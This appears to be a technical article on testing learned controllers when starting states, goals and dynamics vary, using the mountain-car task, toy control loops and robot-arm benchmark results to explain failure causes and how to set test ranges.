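# Testing learned controllers when starting states, goals and dynamics are uncertain

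## The controller, its nominal conditions and what can vary

A controller is a function that turns measurements of a machine and its surroundings into commands for the machine's actuators, such as motors, brakes or valves. Examples include a cruise control that opens the throttle when a car slows down and the program that keeps a two-legged robot upright. Engineers have traditionally written these functions by hand from equations of motion. In a learned controller, the function is a neural network, and training sets its weights. Machine learning researchers usually call the controller a policy.

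Developers train and score a controller under particular conditions, called its nominal conditions, which include a set of starting positions, a target and a motor strength. When the machine is in use, batteries lose voltage, loads change and people move the target. Testing a controller under uncertainty means varying such quantities within stated bounds and checking whether its behaviour stays acceptable.

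### The control loop and how training uses it

At each time step the controller receives an observation, such as a few joint angles or a camera image, and returns an action. The machine and its surroundings then move to a new state, which produces the next observation. The state is everything that determines what happens next, and the observation is the part of it that the sensors measure. A camera on a robot arm, for example, does not measure the weight of a closed box.

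Much of the training and testing takes place in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used standard interface for simulators, the successor to OpenAI Gym. Its "reset" operation draws an initial state and returns the first observation. Its "step" operation takes an action, computes the next state, and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the transition. An episode is a run that starts with a reset. It terminates when the task reaches a final state, such as success or a crash, and is truncated when time runs out.

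The difference between termination and truncation can shape the trained behaviour. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, a car that crosses the line heading for the wall loses no reward, because none can follow. If it only truncates the episode, the training algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have come next, and the car learns to drive as if the race continued.

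Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the controller that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, the discount γ is a number at or just below one that makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over starting states and whatever else is random in training. Imitation learning needs no reward. It collects pairs of states and actions from a demonstrator, who may be a person or another program, and fits the network to reproduce those actions in those states. *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (2020) describes an attempt of this kind, whose aim was to copy another agent however good or bad that agent was. With either method the objective is an average over the runs that training happened to contain. If no training run had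 a weak battery, the objective puts no value on coping with one.

### Starting state, goal and dynamics

Three groups of quantities can differ between runs. The starting state is the machine's position and velocity when the run begins. The goal is where the machine must end up. The dynamics are the physical parameters that govern how an action changes the state, namely mass, friction, actuator strength and speed limit.

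*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) calls all of these context and places them in the standard formalism. An ordinary task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T, a reward R and a distribution of starting states ρ. A change of context can change T, R and ρ, but not S or A. Mass and friction affect T, the goal affects R, and the starting state is drawn from ρ. In the paper's example of a goal change, an agent moves on an empty grid. If the goal moves from the agent's right to its left, the rewarded moves reverse, but each move still has the same effect on the agent's position.

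Of the 145 adjustable quantities in CARL, a library of simulators by Benjamins and colleagues, 99% influence the dynamics and only 4% shape the reward. These figures reflect what the designers chose to expose, so they give little idea of what varies most in the field. They do suggest that a tester using a physics simulator will find far more settings for the dynamics than for the goal.

### The mountain car

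A toy problem from Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990 contains all three groups in five numbers. A car stands in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car has to back up the left-hand hill first and use the momentum. The simulator's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, gives the update rule. With position x, velocity v and an action a between −1 and 1:

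new v = v + a·p − 0.0025·cos(3x)

new x = x + new v

Here p is the engine's power. The simulator clips the velocity at the speed limit in both directions, keeps the position between −1.2 and 0.6, and sets the velocity to zero when the car hits the wall at either end. The episode terminates when the car reaches the goal position and truncates after 999 steps. Each step subtracts 0.1·a² from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100.

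The cosine term is the pull of the slope. It vanishes on the valley floor, at about x = −0.52, and is strongest at x = 0, where it reduces the velocity by 0.0025 at every step. At nominal power the engine can add only 0.0015. Under the update rule, a car that starts at rest on the valley floor and pushes right without pause therefore stalls near x = −0.05 and rolls back. If it pushes left first, it climbs to about x = −1.0, and full power to the right from there carries it to the goal. A car that starts at rest against the left wall and pushes right at full power peaks at about 0.069 per step, so a speed limit much below the nominal 0.07 would hold it back.

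| Quantity | Group | Nominal value | In the observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Starting state | Anywhere from −0.6 to −0.4, all equally likely | Yes, at the first step |
| Starting velocity | Starting state | 0 | Yes, at the first step |
| Goal position | Goal | 0.45 | No |
| Speed limit | Dynamics | 0.07 | No |
| Power | Dynamics | 0.0015 | No |

AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments*, the documentation of the CARL library, lists the same defaults. The nominal conditions already cover a small range because the starting position varies. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documents a separate version of the task, with three discrete actions instead of a continuous push. AutoML gives that version a goal of 0.5 and an engine force of 0.001, so a tester who mistakenly uses those constants for the continuous version gets a weaker engine and a farther goal.

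In the continuous version, a user can change the bounds of the starting position at reset and set a goal velocity when creating the environment. The documentation lists no argument for the power, the speed limit or the goal position. CARL lets the user change all three, but it accepts any value for the power, including negative values that make the engine push backwards, so the tester has to choose sensible bounds.

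### What the controller can observe

The mountain-car controller receives the current position and velocity at every step. These inputs give it the full starting state, but no direct information about the goal, the speed limit or the power.

Two cars at rest on the valley floor show how much this matters. One has the nominal power of 0.0015 and the other has 0.0025. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.0025 as the upper limit in its tests. The stronger engine matches the pull of the slope at its steepest point, so that car can drive straight up the hill, while the nominal car has to back up first. The controller receives the same first observation from both cars, so if it is deterministic and uses only the current observation, it must give both the same first action.

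Benjamins and colleagues call a state of this kind a conflict state. They argue that, for any two contexts, either a single controller is optimal in both or the best action differs between them in at least one state. An optimal controller for a whole set of contexts is therefore guaranteed to exist only if the context is one of its inputs. This result concerns optimal behaviour, which is a stricter standard than most testers need. For example, a strong car that backs up unnecessarily can still reach the goal, but it takes longer.

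A controller with memory can infer the power from the gain in velocity over one step. Benjamins and colleagues note that feeding a network several recent frames at once supplies context implicitly in the same way. A designer can also add the quantity itself to the observation. When Benjamins and colleagues did this for a simulated walker in a medium of varying viscosity, the walker learned faster and ended with a higher score. For a pendulum of varying length, they found no meaningful difference in the mean. On a real machine, the added value would come from an imperfect measurement. *CARL* (2021), an earlier account of the library, proposes adding noise to the context values to study that case.

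### Test condition, test range and deployment range

One complete choice of values for everything uncertain is a test condition, written w. For the mountain car it is a list of five numbers:

w = (starting position, starting velocity, goal position, speed limit, power)

so that w = (−0.5, 0, 0.45, 0.07, 0.0015) is one of the nominal conditions. Ghosh and colleagues varied these five quantities, as did Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*. The update rule contains no randomness, so each w fixes the entire run, provided that the controller is deterministic as well. Some trained controllers draw their actions at random; the tester then has to switch the randomness off or repeat every condition.

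Five numbers are enough because each keeps its value for the whole episode. Disturbances that change from step to step make w much longer. In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues simulated a car that uses an unreliable distance sensor to brake for an obstacle, and w held 100 sensor readings, one for each time step.

The test range W is the set of conditions that the tests are meant to cover. It is often defined by an interval for each quantity and includes every combination of values within those intervals. The deployment range is the set of conditions that the controller will meet in use. Suppose W covers power from 0.0010 to 0.0020, but cold weather reduces the battery power of cars in service to 0.0008. A controller could then pass every test in W without being tested on the cold cars. A team could also spend weeks fixing a failure at 0.0020 for a car that may never be built.

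Ghosh and colleagues placed their intervals around the values used in training because a simulator's parameters are estimates of the true ones. They state that this ensures that the counterexamples can occur in the real system, but this is true only to the extent that the width of each interval reflects the actual error of the estimate.

The range of conditions used in training may differ from both W and the deployment range. Benjamins and colleagues show that what a test measures depends on how its conditions relate to those in training. A controller has to interpolate when it is tested at friction levels between those used in training, and to extrapolate when it is tested on goals farther away than any in training. Success at interpolation is weak evidence that a controller can extrapolate.

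### The tester's question and the order of the work

Let φ(w) be the robustness value of the run that w produces, which is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it violates it. The tester can then ask whether φ(w) > 0 for every w in W. A single counterexample disproves this, but when W is continuous, a finite number of successful runs cannot by itself prove it.

The tester can also ask how often the controller fails, that is, the probability that φ(w) is negative when w is drawn from a stated distribution. Answering this requires more input, because someone has to specify how likely each condition is. The two answers can lead to opposite conclusions. A controller that fails in one condition out of a million does not succeed for every w, but its failure rate may be acceptable for a warehouse trolley.

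Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a task between these, finding the most likely failure. They also distinguish verification, which proves that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which ensures that it fulfils its purpose in its operating environment. A result about W alone can at best provide verification.

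Corso and colleagues break the work into defining the safety property, choosing a cost function to guide the search, choosing an algorithm, and running it until it finds a counterexample or has covered the space well enough. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook, likewise start from the formulation of the problem and treat sampling methods before formal ones. With the choice of range added at the start and the check against deployment at the end, the steps are:

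1. Choose the quantities to vary and set bounds for each.
2. Write the specification, and remove the conditions under which no controller could meet it.
3. Sample the test range and estimate the failure rate.
4. Search the range for counterexamples, with the robustness value as a guide.
5. Where the controller and the model are simple enough, try to prove that no counterexample exists.
6. Compare the simulator and the test range with the conditions of use.
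7. Repair the controller or restrict its use, and test again.

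## Why a controller that works in nominal conditions fails nearby

A controller can fail close to its nominal conditions for several reasons, and more than one can act in the same run. These causes need different tests. For example, varying the starting position will expose a controller that was trained on too few positions, but it will not reveal that a stronger motor makes the control loop unstable.

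Much of the evidence comes from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks that turn camera images, a written instruction and often the arm's reported pose into motion commands. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models complete more than 95% of LIBERO's episodes under nominal conditions.

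### Starting states that training never visited

Training constrains a network's output only at the states visited during training. In imitation learning the demonstrator chooses those states, and a skilled demonstrator rarely strays from a good path. Suppose the trained controller leaves the path with probability 0.01 at each step and never gets back, because the demonstrations contained no recoveries. The chance that it stays on the path for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real controllers sometimes recover, so this is a pessimistic case. A new starting state makes failure more likely, because the run begins off the path and an error at the first step can take it even further from the training states.

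Reinforcement learning explores, so it visits more states than a demonstrator would, but its runs still begin from starting states the designer chose. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* that the standard simulated tasks of the time were so limited that they produced controllers specialised to a single trajectory. When they trained with more varied starting states, the controllers could recover from large disturbances during a run. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied the physical parameters of several tasks, including mountain car, and tested both inside and outside the training range. Overall, standard algorithms generalised better than algorithms designed to generalise.

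*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the starting state affects ten vision-language-action models. It changed the arm's initial joint angles at random, by between 0.1 and 0.5 radians, and kept the task the same.

| Model | Success from the nominal pose (%) | Success from changed poses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 43.7 |
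| Nora | 87.9 | 41.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 36.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all tasks jointly | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 30.2 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 24.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 |

Even UniVLA lost almost half of its successes, and nominal scores predicted the losses poorly. π0 did better than Nora from the nominal pose but far worse from the changed poses. These tests changed one factor at a time, and the models did worse still when two factors changed together.

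The table shows that the starting pose matters, but we can only infer why. Changing the pose alters the reported joint angles, how the arm looks in the images and the path to the object, all at once. Fei and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' poor understanding of the arm's geometry. Another of their results fits a simpler explanation, that the models had not been trained on these starting poses. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, image noise and added objects, but no changed starting poses. On their benchmark, success under changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success from changed poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

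In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) varied the starting poses used to train a simulated humanoid to pick up an apple with either hand and put it on a plate. In an early set of 306 demonstrations, the robot began in one of two poses, depending on where the apple was. The trained controller tended to choose a hand based on the pose, and the apple's position had little effect. Jung and Park then collected 304 demonstrations from eight poses, pairing each pose with apple positions on both sides. Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% without wrist cameras, and from 14.2% to 72.5% with them. The number of demonstrations barely changed, so the gain must come from what they covered. It could reflect the wider set of poses, the removal of the link between pose and apple position, or both.

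Even after this change, one starting pose still misled the version with wrist cameras. Jung and Park measured the choice of hand before the grasp with a score:

H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

A_R and A_L are the average sizes of the motions the controller commands for the right and left sides over the first 120 steps, with each joint scaled by its usual variation. H is positive when the right side moves more. The average of H with the apple on the left and H with the apple on the right measures the controller's bias towards one hand regardless of the apple's position, and half the difference between these two values measures its response to the apple's position. At the misleading pose, the controller had a strong bias towards the right hand and responded only weakly to the apple's position. With the apple on the left, it still reached with its right hand in 97.1% of runs.

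To test whether the joint angles caused the error, they swapped angles between this pose and a similar one that did not trigger it. Replacing two angles in the right arm cut the right-hand attempts from 7 of 8 runs to 0 of 4, and the reverse swap raised them from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Swapping two other right-arm joints had no such effect: the right-hand attempts were 9 of 9 in the original pose and 0 of 12 in the similar one. But the poses differed less in those joints, so any equally large change might have had the same effect as the first swap. Blanking the right wrist camera's image also reduced the wrong-hand attempts, from 97.1% to 40.5%, so the pose probably causes the error partly by changing that image.

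Jung and Park's study is the most direct evidence that a starting pose can trigger the wrong behaviour, but it covers one task, one robot and one family of models, with few runs per condition. It also suggests that a pose that is difficult for one controller may not be difficult for another. At one of the 17 test poses, success ranged from 15% to 95% across the nine versions they trained.

### Goals that the controller has memorised

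If the goal stays in the same place throughout training, a controller can succeed without observing it. The mountain-car controller has to work this way, because its observation does not include the goal position. Its training episodes end at 0.45, so it was not trained on positions beyond that point. If a tester moves the goal to 0.50, the engine can easily climb the rest of the slope, because its power is 0.0015 and gravity's pull there is at most 0.00055. Whether the car reaches the new goal depends on what the network outputs at positions absent from training.

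Success dropped markedly when Fei and colleagues shifted and rotated the target objects, even though the instruction stayed valid and a robot arm with a camera could in principle find the objects. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely lowered several models' success. With both kinds of change combined, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 77.1% and UniVLA's from 95.2% to 34.3%. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions, but the drop does not prove this, because a moved object also requires a reaching motion that may not have been in the training data.

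In a further experiment, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the target object in the instruction and the success criterion, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm carried out the original task. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO's object tasks hardly changed.

For these models, the scene largely determined the goal, and the instruction had little influence. The experiment does not show whether the arm was moving toward a familiar place or a familiar object. A tester could find out by swapping the objects' positions while keeping the original instruction.

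### Changed dynamics and the stability of the loop

A controller that observes everything it needs can still fail if its commands have a different effect than in training. The smallest example has a single number x, the distance from the target, and a controller that orders a correction of k·x at every step:

x′ = x − g·k·x = (1 − g·k)·x

Here x′ is the next distance and g is the actuator's gain, the ratio of the movement delivered to the movement commanded. Let k = 1.5. At the nominal gain, g = 1, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x goes from 1 to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. The controller overshoots but converges. At g = 1.4 the factor is −1.1, so x goes from 1 to −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33, and its magnitude keeps growing without limit.

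The loop converges when g·k is between 0 and 2, so with this controller it converges for gains up to 1.33. At a gain of 1.3, the error is multiplied by −0.95 at each step, and about 36% of it remains after 20 steps. With k = 1, the loop would converge for any positive gain below 2.

Delay can do the same damage. If each correction uses the distance from one step earlier, the rule becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k·xₜ₋₁

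With k = 1.5, the swings now grow by a factor of about 1.22 per step, even at the nominal gain. The delayed loop converges only if k is below 1.

The result is proved for these loops, and an experiment that changes only the machine helps show how far it carries over to robot arms. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept LIBERO's tasks and changed the hardware in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. It ran 500 episodes for every combination of change, level and group of tasks, and checked that the changed tasks remained solvable. Averaged over all the changes and the eight models that ran all four groups of tasks, the success rate fell from 0.932 under nominal conditions to 0.914 at the mildest level, 0.767 at the middle level and 0.509 at the highest.

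| Change | Size at the middle level | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or farther | 0.448 |
| Scene camera turned | 10° | 0.596 |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 0.692 |
| Directions of all commands rotated | 10° | 0.752 |
| Scene camera's field of view | ±8° | 0.777 |
| Control rate | 50 Hz instead of 20 Hz | 0.786 |
| Table height | ±4 cm | 0.846 |
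| Size of gripper pads | ±15% | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 10 mm | 0.890 |
| Actuator gain | ±20% | 0.908 |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 10 mm and 2° | 0.931 |

Cui and colleagues chose the size of the change separately for each row, so the order does not show that cameras matter more than gain in general. Like a new starting state, the camera changes give the controller images it was not trained on, without altering the dynamics.

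#### Gain and control rate

Gain errors did less harm than the small example might suggest. At the highest level, ±50%, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was still 0.765. MolmoAct's fell from a nominal 0.845 to 0.550, and Cosmos Policy's from 0.973 to 0.618. A controller that corrects only part of the error at each step is far from the limit of stability. With k = 0.5 and a gain of 1.5, the error still shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. Cui and colleagues suggest that most of the models are protected because each command is relative to the arm's current pose, which keeps errors in command size from accumulating, but they did not test this. Their results therefore do not show that a gain error made any loop unstable.

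The control rate mattered more. The models had trained at 20 commands per second (20 Hz) and were tested at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 Hz. At 5 Hz, average success was 0.153. At 100 Hz, success varied widely between models, with 0.93 for π0.5 and 0.14 for Cosmos Policy.

Overshoot explains part of the failure at 5 Hz. At 20 Hz the arm completes about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models have learned to command much larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz the arm completes about 64%, so the same commands move it too far. When Cui and colleagues replayed one sequence of eight commands, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz. This illustrates the mechanism, but one sequence isn't enough to measure how common it is.

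The other part is that the models rarely look. OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight commands before it processes new images, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues tested two remedies at 5 Hz:

| Condition at 5 Hz | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| Four times as long to finish | 0.206 | 0.804 |
| New images as often as at 20 Hz | 0.803 | 0.890 |

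Each value is a model's success as a share of its nominal success. The model usually responded adequately to larger movements if it received feedback soon enough.

#### Rotated and delayed commands

Rotating the direction of every command simulates poor calibration between camera and arm. At 25°, a planned movement of 10 cm ends 4.3 cm from its target, and the average success was 0.279. A controller that measured the remaining distance after every movement would still converge, because with k = 1 each step would remove more than half of the error. The robot models usually act several times between images, which may be part of why they do worse. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Cosmos Policy executes 16 commands between images and averaged 0.781 over the five rotation levels, slightly more than π0.5, which executes five and averaged 0.751.

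X-VLA was barely affected, averaging 0.968, compared with 0.976 in nominal conditions. Its commands specify where the hand should be, while the other models' commands specify how far it should move. A fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error. Cui and colleagues present the link between command type and robustness as an association, since X-VLA was also trained on different data.

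Delay was the most destructive fault in their pilot tests. Carrying out commands 0.4 seconds late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of the benchmark because the software around a model can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with delays of one, three and five steps. On average the models kept 47.7% of their nominal success, and all seven did worse as the delay grew.

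### The same noise at two points in the loop

A robot arm usually has two nested control loops. The learned model issues a movement command in the outer loop, and a low-level controller in the inner loop reads the joint sensors and drives the motors to carry it out. Cui and colleagues first added noise only to the hand pose reported to the model. Average success at the middle noise level was 0.931, almost the same as the 0.932 measured in nominal conditions.

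A smaller experiment with OpenVLA-OFT, on one group of tasks, added the noise to the low-level controller's own estimate of the arm's pose. At 2 cm of noise, the success rate was 0.470, compared with 0.960 when the same noise affected only the pose reported to the model. The likely explanation is that the model finds the arm in the images and makes little use of the reported pose, while an error in the low-level estimate moves the arm to the wrong place. Two of the models, NORA and MolmoAct, do not receive the pose. X-VLA, which needs it to compute its targets, fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the highest noise level. On a real arm, a faulty joint sensor would affect both the model and the low-level controller, so a test that corrupts only the reported pose understates the danger.

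By contrast, the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested kept an average of only 39.1% of their nominal success with noise of 1 to 5 cm and 5° to 15° in the hand pose. Cui and colleagues also tested two of these models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They used orientation errors of no more than 8°, which may explain part of the difference.

Chen and colleagues' test set-up may also have contributed to the losses they measured. Average success was at most 78% of nominal under each of the 22 kinds of disturbance they tried, even though some were mild. One model kept about 68% of its nominal success under both weak and strong motion blur. A loss that does not vary with the strength of the disturbance could come from something else that all the disturbed runs share. Cui and colleagues found that their mildest level of noise lowered performance by only about 2%, and they confirmed that the noise reached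 the inputs that the models use. Their result is better supported for models that rely mainly on images, but settling the matter would require rerunning both tests with the same software.

### Saturation and states that no controller can recover

An actuator at its limit cannot deliver a larger correction, whatever the controller asks for. Let x be the tilt of an object that falls over if left alone, and let u be a corrective push:

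dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1

At x = 1.1, the strongest push, u = −1, still leaves dx/dt = 0.1, so the tilt keeps growing. The same happens from any starting tilt beyond 1 in either direction, and training cannot prevent it. If the limit on the push falls to 0.8, starting tilts between 0.8 and 1 also become unrecoverable. From a tilt of 0.9, a full push under the nominal limit gives x = 1 − 0.1·eᵗ, which reaches zero after about 2.3 units of time. Under the weaker limit, it gives x = 0.8 + 0.1·eᵗ, which keeps growing.

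Tests that vary one quantity at a time can miss this failure. Suppose the controller sets u = −2x, up to the limit. If every test starts within 0.4 of upright, the controller's command never exceeds 0.8 in magnitude, and the runs are identical under both limits. With the nominal limit, the object also recovers from a start at 0.9. It fails to recover only when the larger tilt is combined with the weaker limit.

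The mountain car is a less severe case. At nominal power, the slope pulls harder than the engine pushes between x = −0.31 and x = 0.31. At a power of 0.0008, this stretch widens to between −0.42 and 0.42. A car in this stretch has to roll back and try again, but it can still recover.

The robot-arm benchmarks provide little evidence about saturation. LIBERO's objects mostly stay still until the arm moves them, so a weak arm tends to be slow but has time to recover. In the gain tests of Cui and colleagues, the simulator caps commands, which limits how far a model could compensate for a weak actuator. They don't report how often this caused a failure. The small example is a better guide for machines that can fall, skid or run out of room.

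### Parameters that the controller cannot observe

A controller without memory has to respond in the same way whatever the value of a hidden parameter, as with the two mountain cars of different power. Sometimes no single response works for every value. In the loop x′ = x − g·u, for example, the gain g may be either 1 or −1, as when someone has wired a motor backwards. Any push that brings x closer to zero with one gain drives it farther away with the other, so no controller that uses only the current x can work for both. A controller with memory can make a small push, detect which way x moves and correct its next command.

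A fixed rule may work for all the possible values if they are less extreme. With gains between 0.5 and 1.4, a correction of u = x multiplies the error by a factor between 0.5 and −0.4, so the error always converges to zero. This correction is not the fastest for every gain, but it needs no estimate of the gain. A hidden parameter is therefore a problem only when no single rule is good enough across its range, or when training has produced a rule that works over too little of that range.

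The mountain car shows the second possibility. One controller backs up until the car stops and then pushes right for the rest of the run. Another always pushes in the direction in which the car is already moving. From rest on the valley floor, with the first push to the left, both reach the goal at nominal power, and their scores there give a tester no reason to prefer the second. When the power is reduced to 0.0008, the car backs up only to about x = −0.75 under either controller, then stalls near x = −0.04 on the way right. Under the first controller, it swings between these two points until time runs out. The second controller pushes left as the car rolls back to the left-hand wall, which gives the car enough height to reach the goal. It does this without memory or an estimate of the power.

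In the robot-arm tests, a rotated command, a gain error or a changed control rate does not alter the first image, so the model cannot detect the fault until the arm moves. Cui and colleagues found that replayed demonstrations still worked when they corrected the commands for a known rotation or gain error, which suggests that the models failed because they lacked this information. Extra training on varied images gave almost no protection against these faults. Cui and colleagues did not give any model the hidden value, or a memory from which to estimate it, so their results are consistent with this mechanism but do not isolate it. The closest to a direct test is still the one by Benjamins and colleagues on the walker and the pendulum, which had mixed results.

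## Choosing what to vary, how far and in what form

The test range limits what the later steps can find. To choose it, the tester can first list the candidate quantities, give each a wide provisional interval and drop the quantities that have no influence. The tester then replaces the provisional intervals with bounds from a named source and chooses the mathematical form of the set.

### Listing the candidates

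The list of things to vary starts with the constants and initial values in the equations of motion, because any of them could differ on a real machine. For the mountain car, these are the five quantities in w, the positions of the walls, and the constant 0.0025, which sets the pull of the slope. The published tests keep this constant fixed, although a steeper road would raise it.

The hardware data sheet adds quantities that the equations leave out, such as sensor resolution, delay and operating temperature. The intended use adds loads, surfaces, other traffic and the places where people will put the goal.

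The simulator's own settings are easy to forget. In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) built versions of several simulators that needed more or less computation. Their versions of the cart-pole, a cart that moves left and right to balance an upright pole, differed in the numerical method for solving the equations, the number of digits in the sensor readings and the length of the episode. Any of these can change a result, so a tester who does not vary them should at least record them.

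It is not always obvious whether a setting describes the simulator or the world. In the same paper, the version of a motorway merge that took less compute used a time gap between cars of 1.5, and the version that took more used 1. Shortening the gap changes the traffic condition rather than modelling the same one more accurately. In their 2022 paper, Shahrooei and colleagues treated the cart-pole's motor force as uncertain, with values from 0 to 10. In 2024 they made it a simulator setting with the values 10, 15 and 20, so their list of uncertain quantities no longer included a weak motor.

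### Screening for influence

Each additional quantity makes the range harder to cover, so it helps to find out early which ones matter. A quick way to screen them is to start from the nominal condition, move one quantity at a time to each end of its provisional interval, and compare the runs. This can miss quantities that matter only in combination.

The mountain car's speed limit shows how this can happen. The controller from the previous section, which backs up once and then pushes right, again starts from rest on the valley floor. At nominal power, the car's speed peaks at 0.056 per step on the way right. Any speed limit of 0.057 or higher gives exactly the same run, and a limit of 0.055 only lowers the peak speed slightly. A tester who varied the speed limit only at nominal power would probably drop it from the list of parameters to vary.

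At a power of 0.0025, the same controller backs up to the left-hand wall. The trip from the wall to the goal at 0.45 then takes 29 steps with no speed limit, 30 with a limit of 0.075 and 36 with a limit of 0.055. The speed limit affects the trip time because the stronger engine makes the car fast enough to reach the limit.

A better screen starts from several conditions drawn at random from the provisional range. The tester changes one quantity at a time from each condition and records the change in the robustness value. With ten starting conditions and five quantities, this takes 10 × (5 + 1) = 60 runs. If changing a quantity always produces a robustness change close to zero, that quantity can stay at its nominal value. If the robustness change is large from some starting conditions and small from others, the quantity probably interacts with another one or matters only in part of its interval.

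The results of a screen apply only to the controller tested. A retrained controller may drive faster or use a sensor that the old one ignored, so the tester should repeat the screen after retraining.

### Setting each bound from a named source

A bound is only as good as the reason for it, so writing the reason next to the number lets others challenge it and see what has to change when the hardware changes.

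| Source | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sheet tolerance | Limits that the manufacturer promises for a part | May not cover wear, temperature or installation |
| Measurement | Values from a sample of machines | The next machine may lie outside the sample |
| Fit of the simulator to recorded runs | The parameter values that reproduce the runs about equally well | Errors in the form of the model distort the fitted values |
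| Declared operating domain | The conditions in which the operator permits use | Holds only if something keeps the machine inside it |

Several causes can act on the same quantity, and their effects then multiply. Suppose the mountain car's motor has a nominal power of 0.0015 with a tolerance of ±5%, a nearly empty battery reduces power by up to 15%, and cold weather reduces it by up to another 20%. The highest power is 0.0015 × 1.05 = 0.00158. The lowest is 0.0015 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.00097, compared with 0.00143 from the tolerance alone.

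If a team measures n machines from one production line, the chance that the next machine's value falls outside the range measured so far is 2/(n + 1). This is 50% with 3 machines and 10% with 19, so a team that takes a range from a few prototypes has to widen it. The calculation assumes that the measurements are exact and that production does not drift, so in practice the chance is often higher.

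Fitting a simulator to recorded runs usually leaves a range of possible parameter values, because different values can reproduce the same runs almost equally well. That range is a reasonable first bound for the parameters, but it does not cover conditions that never occurred in the recordings. For example, if the team recorded every run in summer, the fit contains no information about how a cold battery behaves.

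#### Operating domains

A declared operating domain records a decision about the conditions in which a controller will be used. Road-vehicle engineers call it an operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which they designed an automated driving system, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The closest equivalent in aviation is the flight envelope, which limits the combinations of speed, altitude and load at which pilots may fly an aircraft.

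Such a declaration rarely gives a tester numbers. The tester has to convert "light rain" into an interval for the friction between tyre and road, and needs a separate source for that conversion. The range also depends on whether the limit is enforced. If the software prevents a start below −10 °C, the tester can end the range there, with some allowance for thermometer error. If the limit appears only in the manual, some people will exceed it, so the range needs to extend further.

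It also helps to convert the final range into familiar units and check which situations it covers. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) tests the ground-collision avoidance of a simulated F-16 fighter and gives the ranges for the three starting angles in radians. In degrees, roll runs from 36 to 51, yaw from 45 to 67.5 and pitch from about −97 to −90, so the nose points straight down or slightly past the vertical. These are all steep dives, a very small part of what the aircraft can do. The table also lists altitudes from 900 to 4,000 and speeds from 340 to 740 without units, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the lowest dive starts at 900 feet or 900 metres.

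### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

The measured failure rate depends on the range as much as on the controller.

The controller that backs up only once illustrates this. An energy calculation shows that, from rest on the valley floor, it reaches the goal if the power is at least about 0.00106 and fails below that. Suppose a tester draws the power at random, with all values in the interval equally likely:

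| Interval for the power | Origin | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00121 to 0.00158 | Tolerance and battery | 0% |
| 0.00097 to 0.00158 | Tolerance, battery and cold | 14% |
| 0.0005 to 0.0025 | Published tests | 28% |

All three rows describe the same controller, which a team would approve if it forgot to account for the cold. Testing over the published interval would reveal the fault, but it would also count failures at powers far below anything the team's cars produce, so the team might reject a controller that only needs a slightly better battery.

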